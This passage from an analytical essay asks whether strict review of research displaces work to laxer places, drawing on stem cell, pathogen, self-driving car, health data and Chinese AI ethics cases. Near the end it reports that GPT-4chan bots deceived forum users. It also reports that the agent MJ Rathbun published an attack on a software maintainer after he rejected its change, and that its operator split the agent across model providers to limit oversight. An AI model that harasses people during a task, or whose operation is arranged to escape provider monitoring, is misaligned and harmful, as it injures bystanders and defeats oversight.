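The fall began too early for the August announcement to be its only cause. Furman and colleagues estimate that projects take six months to a year to reach publication, so most papers published in 2001 came from work begun before the announcement. They attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election. But that uncertainty would mainly have affected papers from late in the year, so part of the gap probably has another cause.

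One possible explanation is growth abroad. The method compares American output with foreign output, so a foreign surge would look the same as an American decline. If foreign laboratories had published 20% more because they saw the Americans hesitating, American output would seem to be 17% behind even if no American had stopped work. This probably happened to some extent. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) quotes interviews in which scientists and officials in China, India and Brazil described American reluctance as an opportunity.

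### Who recovered, and how

The universities with the most money recovered first. Furman and colleagues found that output at the top 25 American universities fell by about 33% on average, then almost fully recovered after 2003. At other institutions it fell by 46% and recovered only in part. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Some of its scientists ran two laboratories, one with federal money and one without, because the rules required the two to be physically and organisationally separate.

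Scientists without rich donors had fewer choices. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego told The Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, "I would say that I'm limiting my effort in this field". This cutback counts as abandonment in the model of review, and he made it because raising money and equipping a separate laboratory took resources from his other work.

Others changed their materials. When Furman and colleagues repeated their analysis with research on adult and animal stem cells as the comparison, the American shortfall was significant only in 2002 and 2003. They prefer the comparison with RNA interference, because a scientist who couldn't get money for human embryos could easily switch to mouse embryos, so the two kinds of stem cell research would not be independent. This seems right, but it also means that some of the missing papers became papers on mice, by the same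 scientists at the same universities with the same funders.

Work with foreign partners held up best. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign scientists fell in 2001 but showed no effect afterwards, while papers by Americans alone fell much further. An American could analyse the results while a colleague in Britain or Israel grew the cells. This partial displacement is easy to miss because nobody changes jobs.

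Vakili and colleagues concluded that the same policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They searched for papers on human embryonic stem cells by topic and found 1,847 published by 2010. Americans contributed to 34% of them, the same share as in RNA interference and slightly more than in other stem cell research.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so the decade's total is almost no evidence about 2002. Vakili and colleagues also noticed an early lag, and they attribute the recovery partly to state funding, such as the $3 billion that California's voters approved in November 2004. But Furman and colleagues point out that the recovery began in 2004, before much state money had reached laboratories. State money probably better explains where research later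 grew than why the decline ended. From about 2007, output rose in the states that had started paying early and fell in those that never paid.

A national total could also hide a larger effect on the work the policy targeted, making new cell lines, which made up less than a tenth of the papers. Vakili and colleagues cite Moon and Cho, who found that the United States had a somewhat smaller share of this work than of other research on the cells, and that countries with permissive rules had gained ground in it.

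### How many scientists left

Roger Pedersen, the scientist most often mentioned, left the University of California, San Francisco for Britain in 2001. He gave political uncertainty as a key reason, though he decided to go before Bush announced the policy.

Levine surveyed stem cell scientists across the United States to find out whether many were likely to move. They were significantly more likely than biomedical scientists in less contentious fields to have received a job offer in the previous 12 months, according to California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). BioEdge's *ARE STEM CELL SCIENTISTS MIGRATING?* reported that offers from overseas stood out. A third of the domestic offers were in California and about a tenth in Massachusetts, according to Capitol Weekly's *study sees stem cell gold rush*.

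Scientists who receive job offers don't always move, and those in a fashionable field get more offers whatever the rules. Levine also found that stem cell scientists were relatively mobile, especially in states with restrictive policies, and strongly preferred states with permissive ones. His later paper, *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists*, found that permissive policy helped to predict which countries scientists would choose, but that China appealed mostly to members of the Chinese diaspora. Scientists who favor a country in a survey may still never move there, because a supervisor, a mortgage or a spouse's job can outweigh that preference.

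The addresses on scientists' papers are a better record of what they did. Moves abroad by American scientists working on human embryonic stem cells rose briefly in 2003, but the rise was too small to be statistically reliable. The shift to California is clearer. Of the scientists who changed cities, about 5% went there in 2003 and 12% in 2006, after the state had promised billions in funding. So more scientists seem to have moved within the country for money than left it to escape the rules.

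### Countries that banned the work

Some governments went much further than the United States. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries as constrained, among them Germany, Italy, France and Japan, because their laws or customs restricted research on human embryonic stem cells but allowed other stem cell research. They classed 34 as flexible.

| Where the authors worked | Share of human embryonic stem cell papers | Share of other stem cell papers | Share of RNA interference papers |
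|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |

*Papers from 1998 or 1999 to 2010, as counted by Vakili and colleagues. Papers by authors in several countries count for each.*

Constrained countries clearly did less of the work. The flexible countries' share could have grown without any work moving there, because one group's share rises when another group produces less. Suppose constrained countries would have produced 28 of every 100 papers, as they did in other stem cell research, but produced only nine while everyone else carried on as before. The total would drop to 81. The flexible countries' 43 papers would then be 53% of the total and the Americans' 29 would be 36%, which is very close to the real figures even though no work moved in this example.

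The same calculation gives a different result if it starts from shares of RNA interference research. The flexible countries should then end up with 44%, well below their actual 54%, which suggests that they did do extra work. But some of them had a head start. Israeli scientists had worked with Thomson from the beginning, so Israel would probably have been strong in the field under any rules. The figures show that bans cut research at home by roughly two-thirds, but not how much of it moved abroad.

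### Anthrax, Ebola and the cost of permission

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by post, using a false letterhead. No law stopped a private citizen from having them. Congress responded with controls on shipping dangerous microbes. In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American offices, and five people died. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes the laws that followed. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred certain people, such as those convicted of serious crimes, from handling "select agents", the microbes and toxins on a government list. A second law in June 2002 required laboratories holding any of them to register and admit inspectors. Everyone with access has to pass a security check.

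These rules are closer to review than the stem cell policy was, since scientists need permission before they start. They apply to universities, companies and private citizens, regardless of who funds the work, so a professor cannot avoid them by moving to a nearby company.

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) examined published papers to see whether the laws had damaged research on anthrax and Ebola. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that isn't on the list of restricted microbes. Anthrax and Ebola research had grown, with more papers each year and more people and institutions involved, but each paper cost far more than before.

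| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not listed) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

*Paper counts from Dias and colleagues, as Morse reports them. The last column follows from the other two.*

If the cost of ordinary microbiology rose by half, the remaining increase is about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. The rules can't account for all of those increases. Morse, who works at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and helped design the original regulations, notes that Dias and colleagues didn't allow for changes in the kind of research, such as more experiments on monkeys in high-security laboratories. He adds that universities had begun to charge more of their scientists' salaries to grants.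 Federal spending on these microbes also surged after the attacks, and a field that suddenly gets a lot of money spends some of it on buildings and staff long before the papers appear.

The surge also makes displacement hard to detect. New money drew people in while the rules may have pushed others out, and the totals show only the net result. Dias and colleagues found faster turnover because many newcomers soon left. This did not happen with *Klebsiella*. Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. He also reports that more than one prominent scientist announced he would give up select agents rather than comply with the rules.

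*Destruction of Microbial Collections* (Casadevall and Imperiale, 2010) reports at least 13 cases, confirmed by questionnaire, in which laboratories destroyed microbes after the rules came in. Officials tried to find new homes for unwanted collections, and it isn't clear how many would have disappeared anyway for lack of money.

The evidence on foreign collaboration is mixed. American scientists wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues after 2002. Collaboration on anthrax shrank, but only in research that did not require live, virulent bacteria, which restrictions on handling those bacteria would not easily explain. People interviewed by Dias and colleagues said their partnerships had survived but slowed, mostly because of the paperwork for sending samples abroad. Co-author counts would miss an experiment that a foreign group did alone because an American group had dropped it.

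The rules may well have made the work safer, though it's hard to prove. Between 2004 and 2010 laboratories sent the government 727 reports of losses or accidental releases, and none of theft. Morse adds that anyone with some training can still find many of these microbes in nature. Danger can also come from inside institutions. Federal investigators concluded that the anthrax in the letters, the worst case, came from a US government laboratory.

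### The pause on gain-of-function research

In October 2014, after safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more easily spread among them through the air. The government asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. Tests of natural strains could still be funded unless the tests were likely to make the strains more dangerous, and an agency head could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

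NIH identified 21 projects that the pause affected, and later let ten continue, five on influenza and five on MERS. The other 11 are too few for the kind of analysis Furman and colleagues did. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, and HHS began reviewing proposals before funding them if the research was likely to make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous. By 2019 HHS had approved influenza projects at the two laboratories, in Wisconsin and Rotterdam, whose work on bird flu in ferrets had started the controversy in 2011. At least some of the work was therefore delayed and then resumed at the same laboratories. The pause also applied to American money spent abroad, so a scientist could not keep an NIH grant by moving the experiment to a foreign partner.

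The argument that the pause drove research overseas rests mainly on the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. During the pause, the institute received NIH money through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied how animal viruses infect people. The institute's scientists combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. In one experiment, they infected mice that had a human version of the receptor the viruses use, and some of the combinations made the mice sicker than the original virus did. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, argues that this was the kind of gain-of-function research that the pause was meant to stop. Some politicians go further and say that American officials moved the work to China to get around their own rule.

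NIH officials replied that the pause did not apply because nobody had shown that the bat viruses infected people. In 2016 they let EcoHealth go ahead on condition that it stop work and tell them if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. HHS later barred EcoHealth from federal funding.

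This would not be a case of displacement even if critics are right that officials read their own rule too narrowly. NIH awarded the grant several months before the pause began, and the project was in China because the bats and the people who collected samples from them were there. Evidence of displacement would be an experiment that an American laboratory dropped in 2014 and Wuhan then took up. In the nearest American equivalent, scientists at the University of North Carolina were building similar combinations of bat coronaviruses with a Wuhan scientist, and NIH reviewed their work and allowed it to continue.

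Knowing how the Covid-19 pandemic began would not show whether the American pause moved research elsewhere. Even if the pandemic started in a laboratory, that would not establish that the pause had sent the work there, and if it started in an animal market, other research might still have moved. NIH says the viruses in its grant were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have turned into it, but it did not fund everything the institute did.

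### The 2025 order and private money

On 5 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and suspended it for such research in the United States until officials had written a new policy. The order's definition of this research is wider than the one used in 2014 because it covers any infectious agent or toxin, if the work could have one of several listed dangerous outcomes. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

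Unlike the 2014 pause, the order addresses research without federal funding, but it doesn't restrict that research directly. It gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy to limit and track such work, and told them to propose legislation where their existing powers fell short, so a company that funds its own experiments had no new duty when the order was signed. Some of the company's work could still come under the select agent rules if it uses a listed microbe. Those rules also cover genetic material that can produce a listed virus, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that this coverage is limited to whole genomes, which leaves a gap.

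In the summer of 2025, NIH suspended dozens of studies of disease-causing microbes while it worked out which ones the order covered. The new policy was due in early September but was not published by then. Any effect on published papers will take years to appear and will be hard to separate from the effects of other cuts to American science funding in the same period.

### Limits on money and approval of projects

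The stem cell figures put a rough ceiling on displacement. American output averaged 41% below its expected level from 2002 to 2007. Even if every missing paper had appeared abroad, the moved share would be about 40%, between the model's two cases of 20 and 50 projects in 100. The true figure must be a good deal lower, since some scientists gave up, some switched to mice and some published late. Papers written with foreign partners raise it a little, because part of that work moved abroad but still counted as American output.

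Bush's stem cell policy restricted only federal funding, so a Harvard professor could do an ineligible experiment in the next laboratory with a donor's money. If a university committee had to approve every AI project, the political scientist with the persuasive chatbot could not avoid review by finding a donor. Displacement could therefore be higher among projects the committee refused than it was in stem cell research. But a committee can approve most of the projects it reviews, whereas a funding limit blocks a whole category of work.

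The select agent rules are a better guide to the burden of getting permission, though they mostly vet people and laboratories and don't judge whether an experiment is worth doing. Scientists tolerated the rules partly because government funding was generous, and nobody proposes extra funding for AI researchers who submit to review. The HHS review that followed the gain-of-function pause is the closest match, because officials judge each project in advance and consider harm to the public, which an IRB is not supposed to do. However, it has covered too few projects to provide statistics.

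The speed of AI development is also a reason to expect a different result in AI. A virologist who waited three years for the pause to end could resume the same experiment, because the question about influenza was still open. An AI company replaces its models several times in three years, so a researcher who waited that long would be studying a system that nobody uses. A long delay is much the same as a refusal for her, which gives her more reason than the virologist to look for somewhere else to work.

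## Has AI work moved to places with weaker rules?

The clearest case of AI work moving after a regulator objected is Uber's test of self-driving cars. In December 2016 the ride-hailing company began testing self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, its home city, without the permit that California required. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber moves self-driving fleet to Arizona after program shut down in California*, Uber argued that the permit was only for cars that could drive with nobody controlling or monitoring them, and its cars still had someone at the wheel. A week into the tests, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of 16 cars. The next day Uber put them on trucks to Arizona, which required no special permit, as Somerville and Sage (2016) reported in *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*. Arizona's governor,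 Doug Ducey, had been promoting his state on social media as an alternative, according to Galvan (2016) in *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona*.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. At first sight this is displacement with a high relative hazard, because the work had moved from a state that insisted on review to one that didn't.

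But Uber was in Arizona before the dispute. 12 News, a Phoenix television station, obtained an August 2016 email in which an Uber executive told the governor's office that the company would start testing "some self-driving functionality" that weekend, with safety drivers at the wheel. Uber also returned to California, where it got permits for two cars in March 2017, less than three months after leaving, although Fortune (2017) reported that the 16 cars were still in Arizona. Over the following year it tested about 20 cars in California, according to Automotive Fleet's *Uber Ends Autonomous Car Testing in California* (2018). By then it had 40 in Tempe, so the car that hit Herzberg may not have been one of the 16.

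Uber would probably have tested in Tempe even if California had never asked for a permit, though perhaps on a smaller scale. Uber certainly moved 16 cars because of the dispute, but it's much less certain that the dispute is why the accident happened in Tempe.

### What California's rules would have changed

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and had designed that software not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, relying on the operator to step in. The operator's phone was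 streaming a television show, and she looked up about a second before the impact.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction. It listed as contributing factors Uber's weak safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and "insufficient oversight" by Arizona's transport department. Arizona required only that someone, inside or outside the car, direct it if necessary, and Uber never had to submit an application there.

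California's officials reviewed applications and could ask for more documents. Operators needed special training and had to be in control of the car or actively monitoring it. The company had to test in controlled conditions first. It also had to report crashes and each time the automated system disengaged.

These conditions probably would not have saved Herzberg. Uber already gave its operators at least three weeks of training and banned them from using phones, but it rarely checked the recordings from the camera that faced them. In autumn 2017 it also went from two people per car to one so that it could run more cars. The NTSB doesn't mention camera checks or a second person among California's conditions. Uber held a California permit during the year before the crash, so the stricter state had reviewed and approved the company.

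A rule that Pennsylvania wrote partly because of the crash might have done more. Companies seeking a permit to test above 25 mph must put a second person in the front seat or give a lone operator enhanced training. Uber's car was travelling at about 45 mph when it detected Herzberg.

California acted faster. It stopped Uber's cars after a week because they had the wrong paperwork, while Arizona suspended the company's testing eight days after the death. A regulator that requires an application also knows who is testing, so it can respond to a small problem before it becomes a large one. This suggests that moving to Arizona raised the risk somewhat, but nobody can say by how much. The NTSB found no comprehensive study of whether state rules made testing safer, and it warned that California's rules might not be the best approach. Critics argued that California's disengagement reports gave companies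 a reason to let the software keep driving when it should hand over control.

Self-driving car testing continued in California despite its strict rules. By January 2019 the state had issued 62 permits for testing with an operator. In Pennsylvania, where the permit was voluntary, all six companies testing on the roads had applied for one, and officials told the NTSB that companies valued it as a stamp of approval. One of the six was Uber, which resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018 with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph. These counts leave out any company that avoided the two states from the start. Still, most companies that wanted to test near California's engineers and investors evidently accepted the permit requirements.

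The comparison with academic research has limits. A company ran the road tests, no university committee was involved, and the people at risk were passers-by who had not consented. Road testing is also unusually easy to observe. A car needs a registration, which the state can revoke, and reporters could cover the fleet's departure on trucks. If the political scientist with the persuasive chatbot sent her study to a colleague in Arizona, the move would go unnoticed.

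### Health data from poorer countries

A developer can also keep its researchers at home and collect its data somewhere else. In 2019 the philosopher Luciano Floridi used the term "digital ethics dumping" for moving data collection that would be unacceptable in Europe to countries with weaker laws. The paper by van Kolfschooten and colleagues that compared AI with the offshoring of drug trials applies the idea to medical AI.

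Their argument begins with the need for data. A developer of software that detects tuberculosis from the sound of a cough, for example, needs recordings from many patients. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, prohibits processing health data except under certain conditions, such as explicit consent. The AI Act and the EU's rules on medical devices add requirements for data quality and product safety. European health records are also scattered across incompatible systems, and the hospitals and insurers that hold them often want a high price. Developers therefore have reasons to go to countries with large, diverse populations and weak enforcement, especially in sub-Saharan Africa.

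Researchers have documented a good deal of data collection in Africa. In 2016, Facebook launched a service in more than 20 African countries that gave people free access to a limited list of websites, and in 2018 Google helped provide free Wi-Fi in Lagos. The researchers also cite work showing that foreign companies track people online without informed consent, and that some African governments get free AI tools in return for access to citizens' data.

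The link to European rules is an inference. The paper says the rules "may incentivise" offshoring, but accepts that Facebook's and Google's projects may not be a direct result of EU regulation. It adds that the full scope of offshoring is "difficult to trace" because companies keep their data agreements and development methods private. As evidence that strict data protection sends work abroad, it cites a study suggesting that such protection affects where companies run clinical trials. None of its examples shows displacement, which would mean a developer giving up on European patients and collecting the same data in Africa instead.

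Much of this collection would probably have happened whatever the EU did. Facebook and Google make money from data about people everywhere, and Facebook's African service started two years before the GDPR took effect. A developer who found it too difficult to get European patients' data could also try to get Americans' data, since the United States has no general federal privacy law. The AI Act can't have had much effect yet, because the EU has postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, which include most medical AI, until December 2027 at the earliest.

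There is also a good reason to collect health data in Africa. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues themselves note that a breast cancer detection tool worked less well in sub-Saharan Africa than in rich countries. A developer who wants to fix that has to use data from African patients. Collecting the data is ethics dumping when the people who supply it haven't consented or don't benefit.

The legal gap also looks narrower than they suggest. They argue that the GDPR doesn't bind EU-based developers who train models on data from people elsewhere. But the regulation covers processing in the context of an EU establishment's activities, wherever the processing takes place, and it protects people regardless of nationality or residence. A Dutch company that gathered Kenyan patients' records for its own model would normally have to comply. The gap does exist for a company that collects the data without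 involving a European office and later sells the finished product in Europe, since the AI Act's quality rules don't require it to show that the patients consented.

A university committee could close part of the gap by asking where a dataset came from. American IRBs often don't ask, because public data and data without names usually fall outside their review, no matter how the original collector got them.

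### Is review weaker in China?

Opponents of AI regulation often say that strict rules will let China take the lead in AI. For university research, this could mean that researchers would move to China, or that Chinese teams would take up projects American teams dropped. Neither case includes work that Chinese laboratories were going to do anyway.

The claim also assumes that a project would face less review in China, which is wrong on paper. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), a set of general trial measures that came into force that December, makes companies responsible for ethics review in the same way as universities, research institutes and hospitals. An organisation working on AI in an ethically sensitive area must set up a review committee. The measures cover research on people and animals, as well as other work that could create ethical risks for health,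 the environment or public order. They probably cover the malware study, since malware is a threat to public order.

According to Mondaq, a legal news service, a committee must have at least seven members, two more than an IRB needs. At least five must attend, and approval requires two-thirds of those present instead of a simple majority.

More detailed rules for AI followed. Ten government departments adopted them on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, and published them two weeks later. The unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* shows how the process works:

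1. The person in charge of a project applies to the organisation's own committee, with a description of the algorithms, the data sources, the expected uses and the ethical risks. An organisation without a suitable committee must use an outside service centre.
2. The committee has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or refuse it, and can extend this in complex cases. An applicant has three working days to appeal.
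3. Three kinds of high-risk work then go to a panel of experts organised by the government, which has another 30 days.
4. The committee reviews approved projects again, usually at least once a year, or every six months if they are high-risk. It can suspend or end them.

Three kinds of system count as high-risk: human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health; systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise people; and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at risk.

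The political scientist's persuasion study would almost certainly fall into the public opinion category. In China she would need approval from her committee and then from the experts, which would take about two months if everyone met the deadlines.

| | American IRB under the Common Rule | China's ethics review of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Privately funded company research | Usually not covered | Covered if it may pose ethical risks |
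| Research without human subjects | Not covered | Covered if it may pose ethical risks |
| Possible misuse of the results | Members should not consider long-range effects | Applicants must assess risks from expected uses |
| Deadline for a decision | None | 30 days, with extensions |
| Second review by government experts | No | Yes, for high-risk work |

If American universities adopted strict review of AI, they would move closer to China's written rules, and a researcher who went to China to escape a committee would have to apply to another one. The Chinese rules also apply more widely than the hypothetical university's strict review, which covers only its own staff and students.

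The written rules are weak evidence of how review works in practice. The 2026 measures contain no penalties of their own and leave punishment to other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. In May 2026 the industry ministry started a pilot programme for AI ethics review, beginning in regions that host national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). There seem to be no published cases of a company being punished for skipping the review. An organisation's own committee does the first review, and a company that wants to release a product may pressure its committee, as Facebook could have pressured its review panel.

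The expert review may also be unnecessary for a system that already needs registration or approval under China's rules on generative AI or algorithms, if those rules take ethics into account. This exemption will probably help companies more than universities, because a company launching a chatbot has to register it while a professor running an experiment may have nothing to register. Chinese professors could then face more review than Chinese companies for similar work, which is the imbalance that critics of strict review fear in America.

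The Chinese system also has a different purpose. In its introduction to an earlier draft of the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the committees' job as confirming that technology neither endangers lives nor undermines "the Communist Party-led social order". A study of how chatbots change people's views on government policy could therefore be harder to run in China than in almost any democracy, while a project on recognising faces in a crowd might be easier to run there than at an American university that worried about surveillance. Whether strict review at home would send work to China probably depends on whether the Chinese government wants that work done.

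Some American researchers would consider moving after a committee had turned away only a few, but most would be unlikely to choose China. In Levine's study of stem cell scientists, China appealed mainly to members of the Chinese diaspora. That appeal could matter more in AI, where many researchers at American universities come from China and would be returning home. Even then, a good salary or a visa problem may do more to persuade them to leave than an ethics committee.

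University review could hardly decide the race to build the most capable models, because companies build nearly all of them. The argument about China, which some people use against university committees, is much stronger against a national law that held up every large AI company.

### What can move and what can't

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and enough electricity for a city. Only some places have both, and a new site takes a year or more to build. The United States has also restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the details several times. A company can't move a cluster as quickly as Uber moved its self-driving cars, but it can choose where to build the next one. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues describe a recent surge in data centres in Africa, often built with international loans. But a company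 choosing a site also has to consider power, land, taxes and export rules, so ethics review is unlikely to be a high priority.

Most university projects need far less. The persuasion study would use a commercial model over the internet, and the malware study could run on a model that anyone can download and a few rented chips, so neither has any equipment to move. At current prices, the model fees for the persuasion study's 2,000 ten-minute conversations would probably be a few hundred dollars, and paying the participants would cost several thousand.

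A professor in Michigan can also rent chips in Norway and run an experiment on them without leaving her office. But her university's committee still has authority over her as an employee, so moving the computing doesn't let her avoid review. To do that, she would have to hand the project to someone the committee doesn't cover, which may mean giving up some of the credit. Losing credit matters to an academic, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than taking a job in another country.

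Some stages of the same work are also easier to move than others. A company may need a huge cluster to train a model, but the finished model is a file that anyone with a copy can adapt on much smaller equipment. Rules that depend on the location of large clusters can therefore cover training but miss later experiments. A company that keeps the file to itself and sells access can still refuse customers.

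Strict academic review would therefore fall mostly on the AI work that is easiest to move, since the work that is hardest to move is done in companies, which university committees don't cover. Some small projects might still stay, just as companies applied for permits in California when they could also have tested in Arizona. But those companies had a business to run near San Francisco, while a researcher with a laptop and a co-author abroad has much less reason to keep an experiment where it is.

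## What reaches AI researchers who belong to no institution?

A researcher with no employer can avoid review without help from a colleague abroad. For example, no committee has authority over a doctoral student who leaves her programme and runs a persuasion study from home. Opponents of strict norms for AI research warn that many people would do something similar.

### The black-market argument

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) includes an early version of this warning, although the institute favoured stricter norms. It wanted journals and conferences to judge a paper's dangers as well as its quality. Under one proposal, each reviewer would rate the likelihood of various risks from 0 to 5 and multiply each rating by a weight for how bad the outcome would be. If the average total passed a threshold, the editors could reject the paper, send it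 to outside experts or publish it on stricter terms.

The institute admitted that this could create a "black market" for research. Researchers might release rejected papers some other way, and the work could become more dangerous because other researchers would no longer scrutinise it.

The institute thought large-scale displacement unlikely. Most people in AI belong to universities or companies and need reputable publications to advance, so a risky paper without the backing of a journal or institution does little for them. They would have more reason to choose projects that met the new standard. The institute also expected rejected papers to get very little attention, whereas publication in a respected journal brings press coverage and makes readers less critical.

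The institute's examples only partly support the point about attention. One is a study that claimed to detect people's sexual orientation, which the press covered widely even though leading AI researchers debunked it. This supports the point because publication had made the study look legitimate. But the institute also says that dubious work from low-quality journals and preprint servers, which post papers without peer review, has strongly affected public opinion of AI.

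This argument was about publication, and it is a weaker objection to prior approval. An author whose paper a journal rejects has already done the work and can put it online in an afternoon, but a researcher whose project a committee refuses still has to find the money, time and participants. Each refusal therefore probably pushes less work outside the review system. But a committee that reviews every project would refuse or delay many more people than a few cautious editors would.

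The institute also suggested keeping a record of papers rejected as too risky, including the authors' affiliations. Someone could have used this record to count how many later appeared elsewhere, but no such count seems to exist.

### A bot on 4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a YouTube channel, ran an experiment that no committee had reviewed, as far as published accounts show. He took GPT-J-6B, a language model that the research group EleutherAI had made public, and trained it further on three and a half years of posts from /pol/, a notoriously racist board on the forum 4chan. According to *Automated Trolling*, the posts came from a public dataset of more than 134 million.

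Kilcher then used the model, GPT-4chan, to run bots that posted on the same board, without telling its users. The Gradient reported that the bots wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, half of them within 24 hours. Many users were confused at first but soon guessed from the number of posts that a bot was writing them. Kilcher kept logs of the conversations and offered them to AI researchers. He also published the code and put the trained model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

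Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical AI researcher, wrote that the experiment "would never pass a human research #ethics board", as The Next Web reported. She was probably right, since the bots deceived people who had not agreed to take part and might have been vulnerable. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, thought the bots could have pushed somebody "over the edge". Nobody seems to have shown that they did. In the discussion on Hugging Face's *ykilcher/gpt-4chan* page, someone challenged Oakden-Rayner to name a concrete harm that older models, or a list of swear words, could not have caused. Kilcher defended the experiment in Fortune (2022) by saying it had started a discussion about AIs interacting with people online.

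Review doesn't seem to have pushed Kilcher out of a university. He called the project a "prank and light-hearted trolling", according to The Algorithmic Bridge, and the accounts mention no committee that refused it and no funder that could have required approval. Oakden-Rayner's comment is evidence that a committee would have stopped the experiment if asked, but not that the existence of committees caused Kilcher to do it outside one.

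Hugging Face is the only organisation known to have restricted the model. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, first decided to leave the model up but switch off the feature that let visitors try it on the site, according to a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database. He thought it was useful to learn how a model trained on such data would behave. The company later removed the model, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,000 times.

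### An agent with an anonymous owner

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free software library that scientists use to draw charts. According to Willison (2026), an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor change to make the library faster, and Shambaugh closed the request. The agent behind the account, known as MJ Rathbun, then posted a link to a blog entry it had written accusing him of prejudice. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model use a computer and online accounts with little supervision.

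The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh quoted the operator's statement at length in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his blog, The Shamblog. The agent's main job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator "kind of framed this internally" as a "social experiment", but described no hypothesis and no plan for collecting results.

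The operator claimed to have sent the agent little more than five- to ten-word replies, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent posted it. The operator's statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say", but apparently a "not" was left out by mistake. When people criticised the attack, the operator told the agent to be more professional, but left it running for six days after the post.

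Nobody can check this account, because the operator is anonymous and could have invented all of it. The operator also offered only what Shambaugh called a half-hearted apology. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack with little involvement from the operator, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person did it all while pretending to be an AI. He noticed that the agent had been active for 59 hours without a break, and that its long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them.

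If the operator's account is true, the project probably wasn't systematic enough to count as research under the Common Rule. Strict university review wouldn't have applied either unless the operator worked at a university, so this is another case of work that review never covered. There is no evidence that the operator ever asked a committee for approval or would have run the agent at a university if review had been lighter.

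The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This weakens the model provider's power to close an account, which is one of the few checks on people who work from home.

### How the replies have aged

The institute's point about careers still holds for academics. The political scientist with the persuasive chatbot could not use an anonymous paper to get a promotion or a grant. But a journal's rules have little influence on people who don't want what journals offer. Kilcher had an audience on YouTube, and the operator of MJ Rathbun stayed anonymous and took no credit.

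The institute also assumed that few people outside institutions had the skills to build risky and innovative AI. That was already doubtful in 2022, when Kilcher combined a free model with a free dataset. The operator in 2026 didn't have to train a model. A short file in plain English described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to back down. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. An individual can now also adapt a downloadable model on rented chips, get an agent to write much of the code and post the results as a preprint.

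Even with these tools, the student would still have to pay her participants, and nobody can train a leading model at home. But losing a university affiliation would barely slow a determined researcher who wanted to do the malware study.

The institute's argument about obscurity is much stronger for bad science than for dangerous tools. A false claim about faces and sexual orientation does damage when people believe it, so keeping it out of respected journals helps. But malware can harm people whenever someone runs it, even if only a dozen people ever read the paper that explained how to make it.

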